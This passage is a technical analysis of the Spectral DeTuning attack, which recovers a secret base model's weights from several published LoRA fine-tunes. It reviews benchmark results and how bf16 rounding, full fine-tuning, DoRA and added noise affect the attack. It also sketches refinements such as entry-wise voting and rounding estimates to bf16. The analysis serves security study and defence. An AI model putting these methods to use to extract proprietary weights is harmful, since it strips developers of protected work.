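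A weaker condition, "local linear regularity", is more useful. *Nonconvex notions of regularity and convergence of fundamental algorithms for feasibility problems* (2012) ties the convergence of projection methods to this condition, which requires only that any nearby matrix close to every set is also close to a point they all share. The sets do not have to still intersect when shifted.

For three variants with independent updates of exactly rank r, the algorithm converges if it starts close enough to W. To see why, let V = W + E, where E is a small error. To a first approximation, N_i absorbs all of E only if E sends every vector orthogonal to the rows of M_i into the column space C_i. Suppose this were true for all three variants, and take a vector x orthogonal to the rows of both M_1 and M_2. Then Ex lies in both C_1 and C_2, which share only the zero vector, so Ex = 0. The same holds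 for the other two pairs of variants. Because the row spaces are independent, the vectors from the three pairs together span the whole space, so E must be zero. Therefore, if E is nonzero, at least one N_i fails to absorb part of it, and the averaged error shrinks in every round.

There is no proof that the algorithm ever gets close enough for this argument to apply. The approximation requires E to be small compared with the smallest part of each update, but the starting average is off by the average of the updates, which can be much larger, as in the rank-two example. The scheduler was designed to help with this stage, but there is no proof that it always succeeds. According to Davenport and Romberg, alternating methods for low-rank recovery have few general guarantees, and their results tend to depend heavily on the starting point. They also note that low-rank recovery from indirect measurements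 is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. This is less of an obstacle here because intersecting column spaces solves the exact three-variant problem directly.

Block and colleagues come closest to analysing the loss itself, though only for symmetric updates of the form UUᵀ, which real LoRA updates need not be. With two tasks, they proved that the loss has no false minima where a search could get stuck, although many different matrices can give zero loss. With three or more tasks, they proved that only the true shared matrix gives zero loss, which agrees with the result for LoRA variants. They also constructed updates for this case that produced false minima, but almost never encountered these when they drew the updates at random and minimized the loss by gradient descent, which repeatedly takes small steps in the direction that reduces the loss fastest.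 Their basic test used three rank-one updates in dimension 10, which is far smaller than a language model.

Their experiments are more relevant than the difference in method suggests. Horwitz and colleagues call Spectral DeTuning gradient-free, but Lewis and colleagues showed that a round of averaged projections is a gradient-descent step on the average squared distance from V to the sets, provided that the sets are sufficiently smooth and V is near a point they share.

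Horwitz and colleagues found cases in which their algorithm made little progress. With five ViT variants of rank 8, the mean squared error of the recovered weights was typically about 10⁻¹⁵·⁶. At rank 32 it was about 10⁻⁴·⁸ in one set of runs and 10⁻⁹·⁶ in another. The larger of these rank-32 errors is no better than the error of about 10⁻⁵·² from simply averaging five rank-16 variants. The matrices are 768 by 768, so unless the five rank-32 updates overlapped, the variants contained more than enough information to determine W, and the algorithm failed to find it.

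An attacker cannot measure the true error but can track the loss. In a Stable Diffusion test over 200 rounds, Horwitz and colleagues found a correlation of 0.994 between the logarithm of the loss and their logarithmic measure of the weight error. With enough independent variants and the correct ranks, a loss that levels off well above the rounding error therefore indicates that V is still far from W. The attacker can then run more rounds, add variants or try a different starting point.

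## How well did it work in the published tests?

Horwitz and colleagues ran four main tests of the attack, Spectral DeTuning, on variants of three public models. Compared with using a fine-tuned variant in place of its base, the attack cut the typical weight error by a factor of about 8,000 in the least successful test and over a million in the most successful. These figures come from a single paper, and nobody appears to have replicated them. The most successful test may also have been easier than the paper describes.

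### The benchmark

Horwitz and colleagues built a benchmark called *LoWRA Bench* (LoWRA stands for LoRA Weight Recovery Attack). It has four sets of 15 LoRA variants and covers 544 base matrices and 8,160 fine-tuned ones.

The ViT set starts from a model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Horwitz and colleagues fine-tuned it on 15 tasks, such as recognising flowers, telling pet breeds apart and counting objects in a scene. All the updates have rank 16.

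Horwitz and colleagues downloaded 15 rank-32 LoRA adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Civitai, a website where people share add-ons for image generators. Each adapter teaches the model a style or subject, such as pastry, lava or small dragons. The paper calls this a test "in the wild", and somebody else had done the fine-tuning for their own purposes. But according to *LoWRA Bench*, a single creator made all 15, so they may share a training recipe. Horwitz and colleagues also merged the adapters into Stable Diffusion 1.5 themselves, which guaranteed that all 15 variants had exactly the same base.

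The other two sets start from Mistral-7B, with rank-64 updates. The researchers used UltraChat, a collection of conversations, for the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) set and UltraFeedback, a collection of answers ranked by quality, for the direct preference optimization (DPO) set. Each SFT model was trained on a random 80% sample, so any two had about 80% of their training data in common.

The paper gives two layer counts for Stable Diffusion, 264 in its overview and 192 in an appendix. The code's documentation also gives 264, according to a copy on Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source projects. The appendix lists only layers of the network that produces the image, but *LoWRA Bench* notes that the fine-tuning also changed the text encoder. Stable Diffusion 1.5's text encoder has 12 blocks with six weight matrices each, which would account for the 72 layers missing from the appendix.

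In each test, Horwitz and colleagues drew n of the 15 variants at random, ran the attack, and repeated this ten times with new draws. They compared the result with two simple guesses at the base, a single unchanged variant and the average of the n variants, which is also the algorithm's starting point.

The benchmark's code merges each adapter into the base model in 32-bit precision just before the attack, so the tests used more precise weights than the 16-bit files developers often publish for language models.

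### W-Error

Horwitz and colleagues score each attack with a measure called W-Error. For each layer, they take the mean squared difference (MSE) between the recovered weights and the true ones, and then average the base-10 logarithm of this number over all m layers:

W-Error = (log₁₀ MSE_1 + … + log₁₀ MSE_m) / m

A lower W-Error is better. Because the differences are squared, the typical error of a single weight is ten raised to half the W-Error, so a drop of two units makes the typical error ten times smaller. A W-Error of −8.7 means a typical error of 10^−4.35, or about 5 × 10⁻⁵, and −16.5 means about 6 × 10⁻⁹.

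The logarithm keeps a few bad layers from dominating the score. If one layer has an MSE of 10⁻²⁰ and another has 10⁻⁶, their plain average is 5 × 10⁻⁷, which would suggest that the attack did poorly on both layers, while the W-Error is −13.

This choice makes the attack look better in one respect. For a sample of five Stable Diffusion variants, Horwitz and colleagues measured a W-Error of −17.6, which corresponds to a typical error of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁹. The plain average MSE was 3.4 × 10⁻⁹, and its square root is about 6 × 10⁻⁵, some 40,000 times larger than that typical error. They attribute the gap to a small number of layers that converged poorly. The attack's plain average MSE was only about seven times lower than the MSE from averaging the five variants. Their formal definition of success sums the errors over all layers, so the poorly converged layers would determine whether the attack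 succeeded. However, those layers made little difference to the images, which were almost the same as the original model's.

### How close were the recovered weights?

The table gives the mean W-Error over the ten draws, with the typical weight error in brackets.

| Test | Rank | Variants used | One variant | Average of the variants | Spectral DeTuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 16 | 5 | −4.6 (5 × 10⁻³) | −5.2 (2 × 10⁻³) | −15.9 (1 × 10⁻⁸) |
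| Stable Diffusion | 32 | 5 | −6.9 (3 × 10⁻⁴) | −7.5 (2 × 10⁻⁴) | −17.8 (1 × 10⁻⁹) |
| Mistral, SFT | 64 | 12 | −8.7 (5 × 10⁻⁵) | −9.3 (2 × 10⁻⁵) | −16.5 (6 × 10⁻⁹) |
| Mistral, DPO | 64 | 8 | −9.9 (1 × 10⁻⁵) | −10.8 (4 × 10⁻⁶) | −22.1 (9 × 10⁻¹²) |

Averaging the variants barely helps. It roughly halves the error of a single variant in three of the tests and reduces it slightly more in the DPO test.

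The DPO error is close to the limit of 32-bit precision. Near 0.01, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 10⁻⁹ apart, so a recovered weight of that size is either exactly right or off by at least about 10⁻⁹. If a layer's weights were all about this size, a typical error of 9 × 10⁻¹² would mean that only about one in ten thousand was wrong. The SFT error is several times larger than the spacing, so the algorithm did not reach the precision limit in that test.

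Precision varied considerably from draw to draw. The standard deviation of the recovered W-Error was 1.9 for the ViT, 2.1 for Stable Diffusion, 1.9 for SFT and 1.2 for DPO, and a difference of 2 changes the typical error tenfold. The advantage over the simple guesses is far larger than this variation. An SFT result two standard deviations worse than the mean would still be about 100 times closer to the base than a single variant is.

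Each of the ten draws takes 12 variants from the same 15, so any two draws share at least nine. The SFT spread therefore probably understates how much the result would vary with newly trained variants.

### Did the recovered models behave like their bases?

For each kind of model, Horwitz and colleagues also compared the recovered model's behaviour with the base's:

- For the ViT, they fed 5,000 ImageNet pictures to both models and compared the activations (the internal numbers that a network computes from its input) at the end of the last block, using cosine distance. This is zero when two lists of numbers point in the same direction.
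- For Stable Diffusion, they generated images from 100 captions and compared them with LPIPS, a measure designed to track how different two images look to people.
- For Mistral, they generated up to 50 tokens of text from each of 100 prompts. They turned the texts into lists of numbers with Sentence-BERT, a model that gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings, and took the logarithm of the cosine distance.

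| Test | One variant | Average of the variants | Spectral DeTuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, activation distance | 0.1 ± 0.09 | 0.05 ± 0.01 | 0.000001 ± 0.000003 |
| Stable Diffusion, image distance | 0.514 ± 0.047 | 0.482 ± 0.012 | 0.009 ± 0.006 |
| Mistral SFT, log text distance | −1.0 ± 0.7 | −1.0 ± 0.7 | −9.3 ± 6.9 |
| Mistral DPO, log text distance | −3.1 ± 4.8 | −3.5 ± 5.2 | −14.7 ± 3.1 |

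The method recovered the weights of the two image models almost perfectly. W-Error was also a good indicator of how the recovered model behaved. Its correlation with the image distance was 0.880 over 200 rounds on Stable Diffusion.

The SFT results are less even, with a standard deviation of 6.9 around a mean of −9.3. With that much spread, some of the recovered texts probably matched the base's almost exactly, while others were about as different as a fine-tuned model's. Such a split is plausible because Horwitz and colleagues used the same random seed for every model. A language model picks each token partly at random, so two models with nearly identical weights and the same seed will usually pick the same tokens. Once they differ in one token, though, the rest of the text can differ too.

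In one published DPO example, the prompt is a question about where pearls are found. The base and recovered models begin with the same words about the history of the pearl trade, while the fine-tuned variant explains how a mollusk forms a pearl. Horwitz and colleagues did not measure whether the recovered models answered dangerous requests that the variants refused, but a near-exact copy of the base's weights should behave like the base here too.

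### What do the DPO distances measure?

The DPO test produced the best results in the paper, but its numbers don't match the paper's description of how the researchers made the variants. Horwitz and colleagues write that each DPO model continued from an SFT model. If so, its distance from Mistral-7B should include the changes from both stages. But a DPO variant is typically 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per weight from the base, compared with 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ for an SFT variant. For both the description and the numbers to be right, the DPO stage would have had to undo about three-quarters of the SFT stage's changes, at a quarter of SFT's learning rate.

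The benchmark's files suggest a simpler explanation, that the merged matrices for the DPO variants may leave out the SFT changes. For each DPO variant, *LoWRA Bench* contains one adapter per layer, lists Mistral-7B as the base, and adds the adapter directly to it. If the DPO stage trained a new adapter on top of the SFT model, that adapter contains only the DPO changes.

The training recipe is compatible with this. The researchers followed Hugging Face's alignment handbook, whose model *zephyr-7b-dpo-qlora* is a DPO fine-tune of a separately published SFT model, trained at the same learning rate. By text distance, the DPO variants were also closer to the base than the SFT variants were (−3.1 against −1.0), which would be odd if the DPO variants contained all the SFT training plus more. However, the spread of the DPO figure is too large for this to settle the matter.

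If this explanation is right, the DPO test recovered W from matrices of the form W + T_i, where T_i is the DPO update alone. A model that had gone through both stages would contain W + S_i + T_i, where S_i is the SFT update. The combined update could have rank 128 instead of 64 and would be several times larger. Three independent variants would still determine W in principle, but no published test shows whether the algorithm would find it. The SFT test doesn't have this problem, so it is better evidence that the attack works on a fine-tuned language model.

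### Rank, scheduling and mixed sets

The ViT tests in which the algorithm made little progress at rank 32 belong to two series that Horwitz and colleagues report in an appendix, each covering four ranks:

| Rank | W-Error, first series | W-Error, second series |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | −15.6 | −15.8 |
| 12 | −15.6 | −15.8 |
| 16 | −13.5 | −15.3 |
| 32 | −4.8 | −9.6 |

Horwitz and colleagues label both series "Using 5 LoRAs" in the conference version and the preprint. One of the labels is probably a mistake, and the second series, which did better at every rank, may have used more variants. If the labels are correct, two series with the same settings differed about 250-fold in typical error at rank 32, and an attacker would need some luck. Precision dropped sharply between rank 16 and rank 32 in both series.

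The runs may also have been too short. The paper lists 300 rounds for the ViT and Stable Diffusion in one place and 200 in another, and it doesn't report any longer runs for the ViT at rank 32.

The rank scheduler, which starts with rank-one updates and gradually increases the limit, raised the share of Stable Diffusion layers that reached a W-Error of −16 or better from 39.5% to 98.1%. It also made convergence more consistent across layers. Much of the method's success at rank 32 and above may therefore depend on the scheduler, though Horwitz and colleagues published this comparison only for Stable Diffusion.

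The paper also reports a test on six Stable Diffusion variants from Civitai with ranks of 8, 32, 32, 32, 64 and 100. The attack reached a W-Error of −14.5, compared with −7.0 for the average of the six. This corresponds to a typical weight error of 6 × 10⁻⁸, which is small, and the paper calls the loss of precision minor. However, the image distance was 0.073, about eight times as large as in the main test. The paper gives no spread for this result.

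Another test used a set of Stable Diffusion 1.5 variants with one variant of version 1.4 mixed in. As expected, the ranks of the pairwise differences identified the 1.4 variant. An attacker who collects models from a public website could realistically mix the two versions by mistake, because they have the same architecture.

### Why did it take more than three variants?

Three variants with independent updates contain enough information to determine the base, but the main tests used five, eight or twelve. Horwitz and colleagues ran all four tests with between 2 and 15 variants and found that the DPO models' text matched the base's only with eight. They don't explain why the numbers are so high, but the likely causes are the algorithm and the particular updates it had to separate. The explanation below is conjecture, supported by some arithmetic on the published figures.

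Rank is one probable cause. The ViT and Stable Diffusion tests used five variants at ranks 16 and 32, while the Mistral tests used more variants at rank 64. In the ViT series, raising only the rank spoiled the recovery.

Rank can't explain why the SFT test used twelve variants and the DPO test eight, since both had rank 64. A difference in how similar the updates were to one another might. The error of the simple average gives a way to estimate this. Treat each update as one long list of numbers, and suppose that all n updates are equally large and that the average cosine between two of them is c. The squared distance from the base to the average of the variants is then

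(1 + (n − 1)c) / n

times the squared distance from the base to one variant. Unrelated updates have c near zero, so averaging 12 of them should cut the squared distance to 1/12, or 8% of its value. In the SFT test the W-Error fell only from −8.68 to −9.30, which means that 24% was left. This gives c ≈ 0.17. In the DPO test, 14% was left with eight variants, close to the 12.5% expected from unrelated updates, and c is only about 0.02.

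The SFT runs therefore seem to have moved the weights partly in a common direction, as one might expect of models trained on overlapping samples of the same conversations. An average cosine of 0.17 is not high, but a few directions can still be nearly the same in every variant, and these slow the algorithm down. For three rank-one updates whose rows are orthogonal and whose columns are only 8 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.99), the algorithm needs about 690 rounds to gain one decimal digit, by the same calculation as for the 26-degree example in the previous section. With twelve such variants it needs about 275. Over the 1,000 rounds of the Mistral tests, three variants would gain about one and a half digits and twelve would gain more than three and a half. In the SFT test, the final error was nearly four digits smaller than a single variant's.

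If this explanation is right, the attacker could make up for missing variants by running more rounds, at least until rounding errors prevent further improvement. The benchmark includes the factors B and A of every update, so anyone could test the explanation by measuring the angles. The published numbers show only what Spectral DeTuning needed under these settings, and a different algorithm might need fewer variants.

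### How much weight can the results bear?

Testing on public bases is not a serious weakness, because the algorithm never uses the base. *LoWRA Bench* warns users to check that their merging code doesn't accidentally pass the base to the recovery method. Because the bases were public, however, the researchers could see the true error when they chose the number of variants and rounds, which a real attacker could not.

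The researchers trained the Mistral variants on samples of one dataset, which probably made the updates harder to separate than those of a developer with several distinct products. But the sets were easier to work with in other ways, because every variant in a set had the same rank and the same adapted layers, and the researchers knew that all of them came from the same base. A developer's releases might mix ranks or training methods, and the only test with mixed ranks used an image generator.

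Stable Diffusion 1.5 dates from 2022 and Mistral-7B from 2023, and both are small by 2026 standards. Their age matters little because the method uses only the weight matrices. Larger models could be easier to attack, since larger matrices leave more room for independent updates of a given rank. The method has not been tested on language models fine-tuned the way people do it in practice. The Mistral tests, for instance, covered only attention matrices, while many developers also adapt the feed-forward layers, which contain most of a language model's weights. The Stable Diffusion test did include feed-forward layers and worked well, so there is no particular reason to expect the attack to fail on them.

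The evidence is strong that the algorithm can recover a base model of up to seven billion weights from a handful of cleanly merged 32-bit LoRA variants. The evidence is much weaker on how many variants a real attack would need, because that number seems to depend on the rank, the similarity of the updates and the length of the run, and the tests varied these factors only in part.

### Follow-up work

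Three arXiv searches and three wider web searches in 2026 found no replication of the results and no improved algorithm. The searches did not cover a citation index or the news, so a little-known follow-up could exist.

Other signs point to little activity. In March 2026 the Hebrew University's page for the paper by Horwitz and colleagues showed a single citation in Scopus, a database of academic publications, though Scopus misses many preprints. The public code has hardly changed since its release. According to Ecosyste.ms, it had 86 stars and four copies by other users in the summer of 2026, and was last updated in April 2025. The documentation listed scripts for testing the attack on other people's models as "coming soon", and they were still missing in a copy from April 2025.

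The searches found only one later paper citing the work, *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories* (2026), which lists it among several others by the same researchers. Related research has mostly examined what else a model's weights reveal. *LoRA WiSE*, a benchmark from the same university, tests methods that use a LoRA fine-tune's weights to estimate how many examples it was trained on.

*Who Built This Model?* (2026) traces which base a model descends from. Several existing similarity measures gave nearly perfect scores to every variant of a shared base, so they could not tell the variants apart, but a measure that compares the directions in the weight matrices could. Changing the amount of training data shifted its scores gradually, and changing the training algorithm, for example from DPO to another method, shifted them more. This is consistent with the idea that the 15 Mistral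 SFT models, which shared a dataset and an algorithm, were harder to separate than a more varied set would be.

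## What defeats the attack, and could a developer rely on it?

In their 2024 paper, Horwitz and colleagues said they knew of no defence against the attack. They added that a developer cannot take back a model people have already downloaded, so any defence found later would protect only later releases. They hoped someone would find a training method that forces an attacker to collect an infeasibly large number of variants.

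Several common practices already interfere with Spectral DeTuning, although developers adopted them for other reasons. Most developers round weights to 16 bits before publishing them, and many fine-tune all the weights instead of using LoRA. But a practice that stops this algorithm doesn't necessarily prevent other methods from recovering the base, and rounding can even expose the base.

### How rounding disturbs the low-rank fit

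The published tests used variants merged in 32-bit precision, but developers usually publish models in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps eight significant binary digits of each number (Altaf, 2026, *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*). The gap between neighbouring bf16 values grows with the size of the number. Between 1/64 and 1/32 (about 0.016 to 0.031), the gap is 2⁻¹³, or about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴.

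Rounding moves a weight by at most half the gap. If all errors in that range are equally likely, their mean square is the gap squared divided by 12. For weights of this size that is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁹, or a typical error of 3.5 × 10⁻⁵. In the Mistral tests, SFT typically changed a weight by 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, not much more than this error, and the DPO variants differed from the base by only 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

Rounding errors have no low-rank pattern, so the difference between two rounded variants normally has full rank. To find the ranks of the updates, the attacker must separate the singular values due to fine-tuning from those due to rounding. The largest singular value of a 4096 by 4096 matrix of independent errors with typical size s is about 128s, which is about 0.006 for the difference between two variants with weights of this size. If the SFT update consisted of 64 equally large pieces, each would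 have a singular value of about 0.023, well above that level. The pieces of the DPO update would have singular values of about 0.006, the same as the largest from rounding. Real updates have unequal pieces, so the weakest parts of an SFT update could also be hidden by rounding errors.

Altaf handles the same difficulty by estimating a "rounding floor", the largest singular value that rounding alone could produce, and counting only the values above it. An attacker could do the same and limit the rank of each N_i to the number of values above the floor. The weaker directions would stay in the estimate of the base, though averaging would reduce them. Nobody appears to have published a test of Spectral DeTuning on variants merged in bf16, so the resulting loss of precision is unknown.

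### When rounding restores the base weights

The calculation above treats rounding errors as random, which is reasonable only when the update is large compared with the gap between adjacent bf16 values. If the base is itself in bf16, each of its weights is already a bf16 value, so rounding to the nearest value exactly cancels any update smaller than half a gap. The published file then contains the base weight.

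*Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (Singh, 2026) shows that rounding always erases a change smaller than 1/512 of the weight and can erase changes of up to 1/256. The table applies these limits to updates of the size found in the Mistral tests, assuming that the base is in bf16 and that the changes follow a bell curve with the same spread for weights of every size.

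| Size of the base weight | Gap between bf16 values | Unchanged by an SFT-sized update | Unchanged by a DPO-sized update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.016–0.031 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 82% | almost 100% |
| 0.008–0.016 | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 49% | 99% |
| 0.004–0.008 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 26% | 83% |
| 0.002–0.004 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 13% | 50% |

*Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan, 2026) merged a LoRA update into Nemotron-3.5, a model with 120 billion weights, and released the result in bf16. Before rounding, the median change to a weight was 1.5% of the gap between adjacent bf16 values. After rounding, only 2.6% of the entries in the adapted matrices had changed, so the other 97.4% are the base's own values. This revealed nothing new because Nemotron-3.5 is public. If the base had been secret, one published variant would have contained nearly all of it, even though a single variant never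 determines W in exact arithmetic.

This update was unusually small by design, and larger updates survive rounding better. In the same run, the merged file kept 7% of the update's size after five training steps and 34% after the hundred steps used for the release. Sandha and colleagues took rounding into account when training the update, but an ordinary LoRA run on the same data kept the same share.

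The part of the update that survives rounding is also no longer low-rank. A few scattered weights move by a full gap between representable values while the rest don't change, and the resulting change pointed in a very different direction from the trained update (a cosine of about 0.26). The attacker would do better to compare the variants one entry at a time than to look for low-rank matrices.

Suppose that rounding leaves 82% of the entries unchanged in each of two variants, and that the other 18% move up or down by one gap with equal probability. If the changes are independent, the two variants agree on about 69% of the entries, and about 98% of those shared values match the base model. With more variants, the attacker can take the most common value in each position. This method does not require the updates to have low rank.

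Rounding can also help an attacker who has only an approximate base. If an estimate is off by less than half the gap between neighboring bf16 values, rounding it to the nearest one gives the exact weight. Even the plain average of the 12 SFT variants, with a typical error of 2.2 × 10⁻⁵, would round to the right value for about 99% of weights between 0.016 and 0.031, but for only about a quarter of those between 0.002 and 0.004. In the layers that converged well, Spectral DeTuning's typical error of 6 × 10⁻⁹ in the SFT test would be small enough for nearly every weight above about 0.00002. The published algorithm doesn't round its estimates, but an attacker who suspects that the base is in bf16 could easily add that step.

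The attacker therefore has two methods that tend to work in opposite conditions. When the gap is large compared with the updates, many published entries are base weights, and when it is small, rounding barely disturbs the low-rank fit. It is an open question how well combining the methods would work for gaps in between, and on real updates that resemble one another.

### Coarser formats and the cost of rounding

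Some developers also publish weights in 8-bit or 4-bit formats, which have wider gaps between the values they can store. When Sandha and colleagues merged the same adapter into a release of Nemotron-3.5 that mixes the two, 93% of the update disappeared, and none of the adapted 4-bit weights changed. An attacker with such a file would have the base's weights in that coarse format, but not the more precise weights the developer made them from. The coarse weights may still be a usable copy of the base.

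Losing the update also hurts the developer, because the update contains the fine-tuning. *Sol-H3* (2026) reports that merging a LoRA update into bf16 weights changed a video model's predictions by 35% relative to the unmerged version, compared with 6% when the merged weights stayed in 32-bit precision. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) compared 51 language-model checkpoints before and after merging in bf16. Only three met the study's standard of identical answers to at least 99% of the test prompts and nearly the same main results.

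Rounding is a poor defence because it tends to remove the developer's changes and leave the base weights. A developer can avoid this by publishing 32-bit weights, but the attack has worked on that kind of file. Training a larger update also helps, since fewer entries revert to the base, but it makes the update easier to distinguish from rounding errors.

### Weights left unchanged by reinforcement learning

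The same effect appears in models trained without LoRA. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Developers usually use a very low learning rate, so each training step changes the weights only slightly.

Several groups have measured how many bf16 weights change in a single training step, mainly to reduce the data they send between computers. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that about 1% changed in models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. *AuroraRL* (Ruan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports 1–3% for most of the models tested, including one with 72 billion weights. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (Gao and Gao, 2026) reports only 0.4–0.5% on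 a smaller model at a lower learning rate.

Despite these figures, fewer than 99% of the weights may be the same when training ends, because the training program keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights in which small changes accumulate until they cross a rounding boundary. Gao and Gao estimate that a steadily drifting weight crosses one every 50 to 200 steps. An attacker has only the finished model, so the relevant measure is how much changed over the whole run.

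Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, compared finished models with the models from which their training started. Reinforcement learning left between 36% and 92% of the bf16 weights identical, while ordinary supervised training of all the weights left between 0.6% and 19%. Some of their results are:

| Starting model | Training | Weights still identical |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Reinforcement learning | 92% |
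| Qwen3-8B-Base | Reinforcement learning | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 36–54% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | Supervised | 19% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Supervised | 0.6% |

A bf16 model released after reinforcement learning may therefore still reveal much of its parent, the model that training started from. This is an inference from the measurements, since all the parents in the table are public and nobody appears to have tried to reconstruct a hidden one this way.

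With only one such model, the attacker would not know which weights had changed. Several models with the same parent would help, but less than the two-variant calculation suggests, because separate runs tend to change the same weights. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues examined one layer of five models trained from the same parent. Of the weights changed by at least one of two runs, 55–60% were changed by both, depending on the matrix, compared with 37–47% if the runs had been unrelated. Where most runs changed a weight, a vote among the variants may give the wrong value. Large weights should be the easiest to recover, because they need larger updates to cross a rounding boundary.

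The attacker would also recover only the immediate parent. Many developers apply reinforcement learning after supervised training, which changes most of the weights, so the attacker would approach the supervised model rather than the pre-trained one. A developer who starts reinforcement learning directly from the pre-trained model, as in the 80% example above, would be more exposed.

How many weights stay unchanged depends strongly on how the model is trained. When Zhu, Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the weights that had stayed the same now changed. Training without a 32-bit copy of the weights leaves more of them unchanged, because rounding erases small changes before they can accumulate. In Altaf's first experiments, which trained all the weights of small language models this way, 77–98% never changed. When he kept the weights in 32-bit precision, at most about one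 in 100,000 stayed the same. Singh examined six matrices in each of 40 public fine-tunes of SmolVLA, a robot-control model, and found that a median of 22% of the entries were identical to the base model's.

A developer can easily check for this exposure before publishing by counting how many stored values match the base model's. A high count means the file contains much of the base weights the developer wants to hide, though a low count does not rule out other attacks.

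### Full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning defeats Spectral DeTuning more directly, because it doesn't limit the rank of the update. Without that limit, any matrix could be the base of all the variants, and the algorithm's estimate stays at the average it started from.

Updates that are only close to low-rank would not be enough for the attack, as Altaf's measurements show. He fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on instruction data and computed the singular values of each update. About 97% of them were at least 1% of the largest, close to the 99.6% for a random matrix. The updates were still more concentrated than noise, since the strongest direction contained 4.2% of an update's squared size, compared with 0.6% for noise.

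A fully fine-tuned update therefore has a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones. Capturing 90% of its squared size took about 54% of all possible directions. Even if an attacker identified the strongest direction perfectly, removing it would reduce the typical weight error by only about 2%. A low-rank method might undo part of the change made by fine-tuning, but it would leave most of it in place.

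Averaging also has a limit, because whatever the variants' updates have in common stays in the average, however many variants the attacker collects. For the Mistral SFT variants, the estimated average cosine similarity between updates is about 0.17, so the typical error would remain at least 41% as large as one variant's. Rounding the average to bf16 might still give the exact value of some large weights. To recover the rest exactly, the attacker would need to know something about the base or how the developer trained the variants.

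Confirming that fully fine-tuned models have the same base is also harder. With LoRA, a model with a different base can be identified because its difference from the others has unexpectedly high rank, but all the differences between fully fine-tuned models have full rank. Altaf found two unrelated published checkpoints from the OLMo 2 family whose difference looked like an ordinary fine-tuning update by his rank measures. Comparing the weights themselves showed that the checkpoints were unrelated. Their cosine similarity was 0.00, compared with at least 0.99 for the ordinary pairs of base and instruction-tuned models he measured.

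Horwitz and colleagues call full fine-tuning the most general and "probably hardest case", but they did not test it. Full fine-tuning uses more memory than LoRA during training but does not make a merged release any larger. Of the practices already in common use, it protects best against the published attack. It is not a proven defence, because a future method could exploit regularities in how training changes weights, and the bf16 results show that the protection can be weak when those changes are small.

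### DoRA

Other adapters also break the assumption that a variant equals the base plus a low-rank matrix. DoRA, a modification of LoRA, trains the length of each column of the weight matrix separately from its direction. After merging, the matrix is

W' = (W + BA)D,

where D is a diagonal matrix that multiplies each column by its own number. The difference from the base is then W(D − I) + BAD, where I is the identity matrix. The second term has low rank, but the first generally has full rank if every column has changed length.

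This happens even if BA is zero. In the following example, the base is the small matrix from the first section, and D multiplies its columns by 1.1 and 0.9:

```
       W'               W             W' - W

[ 2.2  0.9 ]       [ 2  1 ]       [ 0.2  -0.1 ]
[ 1.1  1.8 ]   -   [ 1  2 ]   =   [ 0.1  -0.2 ]
```

The rows of the difference are not multiples of each other, so it has rank two, the maximum.

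However, DoRA adds only one unknown number per column, so it is probably a much weaker obstacle than full fine-tuning. A 4096 by 4096 matrix has 4,096 of these unknowns and 16.8 million published entries. An attacker who found the right scales could divide them out, leaving W + BA, the ordinary LoRA problem. Apart from the low-rank changes, matching columns of two variants differ only in length, so an attacker should be able to estimate their relative scales. A similar rescaling did not stop Zhou, Li and colleagues from finding the low-rank masks in the on-device systems described earlier.

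The variants alone could still determine each column of W only up to its length, because multiplying the columns of W and of every update by the same set of numbers, and dividing them out of every D, leaves all the published matrices unchanged. DoRA starts from the base model's column lengths, so the attacker could estimate them from the variants if training changes them only slightly. This analysis follows from the formula, but the published tests covered only LoRA, so how well an adapted attack would work on DoRA is unknown.

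### Publishing one variant or raising the rank

The simplest precaution is to publish one LoRA variant and offer any others only through an API. In exact arithmetic, the published weights then do not determine the part of W that fine-tuning changed. Users' fine-tunes of the published variant do not help the attacker, because their common ancestor is that variant, not the hidden base.

The drawback is commercial, since customers cannot download the other products. The developer must also keep to the policy indefinitely, because variants published years apart are as useful to an attacker as variants published together. The policy does not solve the rounding problem either, as the Nemotron example shows. The published tests include single variants only as a baseline for comparison, so they do not show what a more inventive attacker could learn from a single variant.

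Relying on a moderately high rank to defeat the attack would be risky, because someone may improve the algorithm, which is short and dates from 2024. In the ViT tests, it made little progress with five variants at rank 32, but it succeeded at rank 64 on Mistral with more variants and more rounds.

Raising the rank enough to guarantee that three variants leave W undetermined would remove most of LoRA's advantage. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, counting equations and unknowns gives a required rank above 1731, where B and A together contain about 85% as many numbers as W. At rank 3072 the attacker would need at least 16 variants, but the developer would have to train 50% more numbers than in full fine-tuning, which they could use instead.

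### Adding noise

A developer could also add a different random matrix to each variant before publishing it. This noise would have full rank and disturb the low-rank fit as rounding errors do, but the developer could choose its size.

If the developer adds independent noise to each variant, an attacker who averages twelve variants would reduce that noise by a factor of about 3.5. For weights between 0.016 and 0.031, keeping the averaged noise above half the gap between adjacent bf16 values would require adding noise of at least about 2 × 10⁻⁴, or roughly 1% of a weight of 0.02. That noise is more than four times the size of the typical SFT update.

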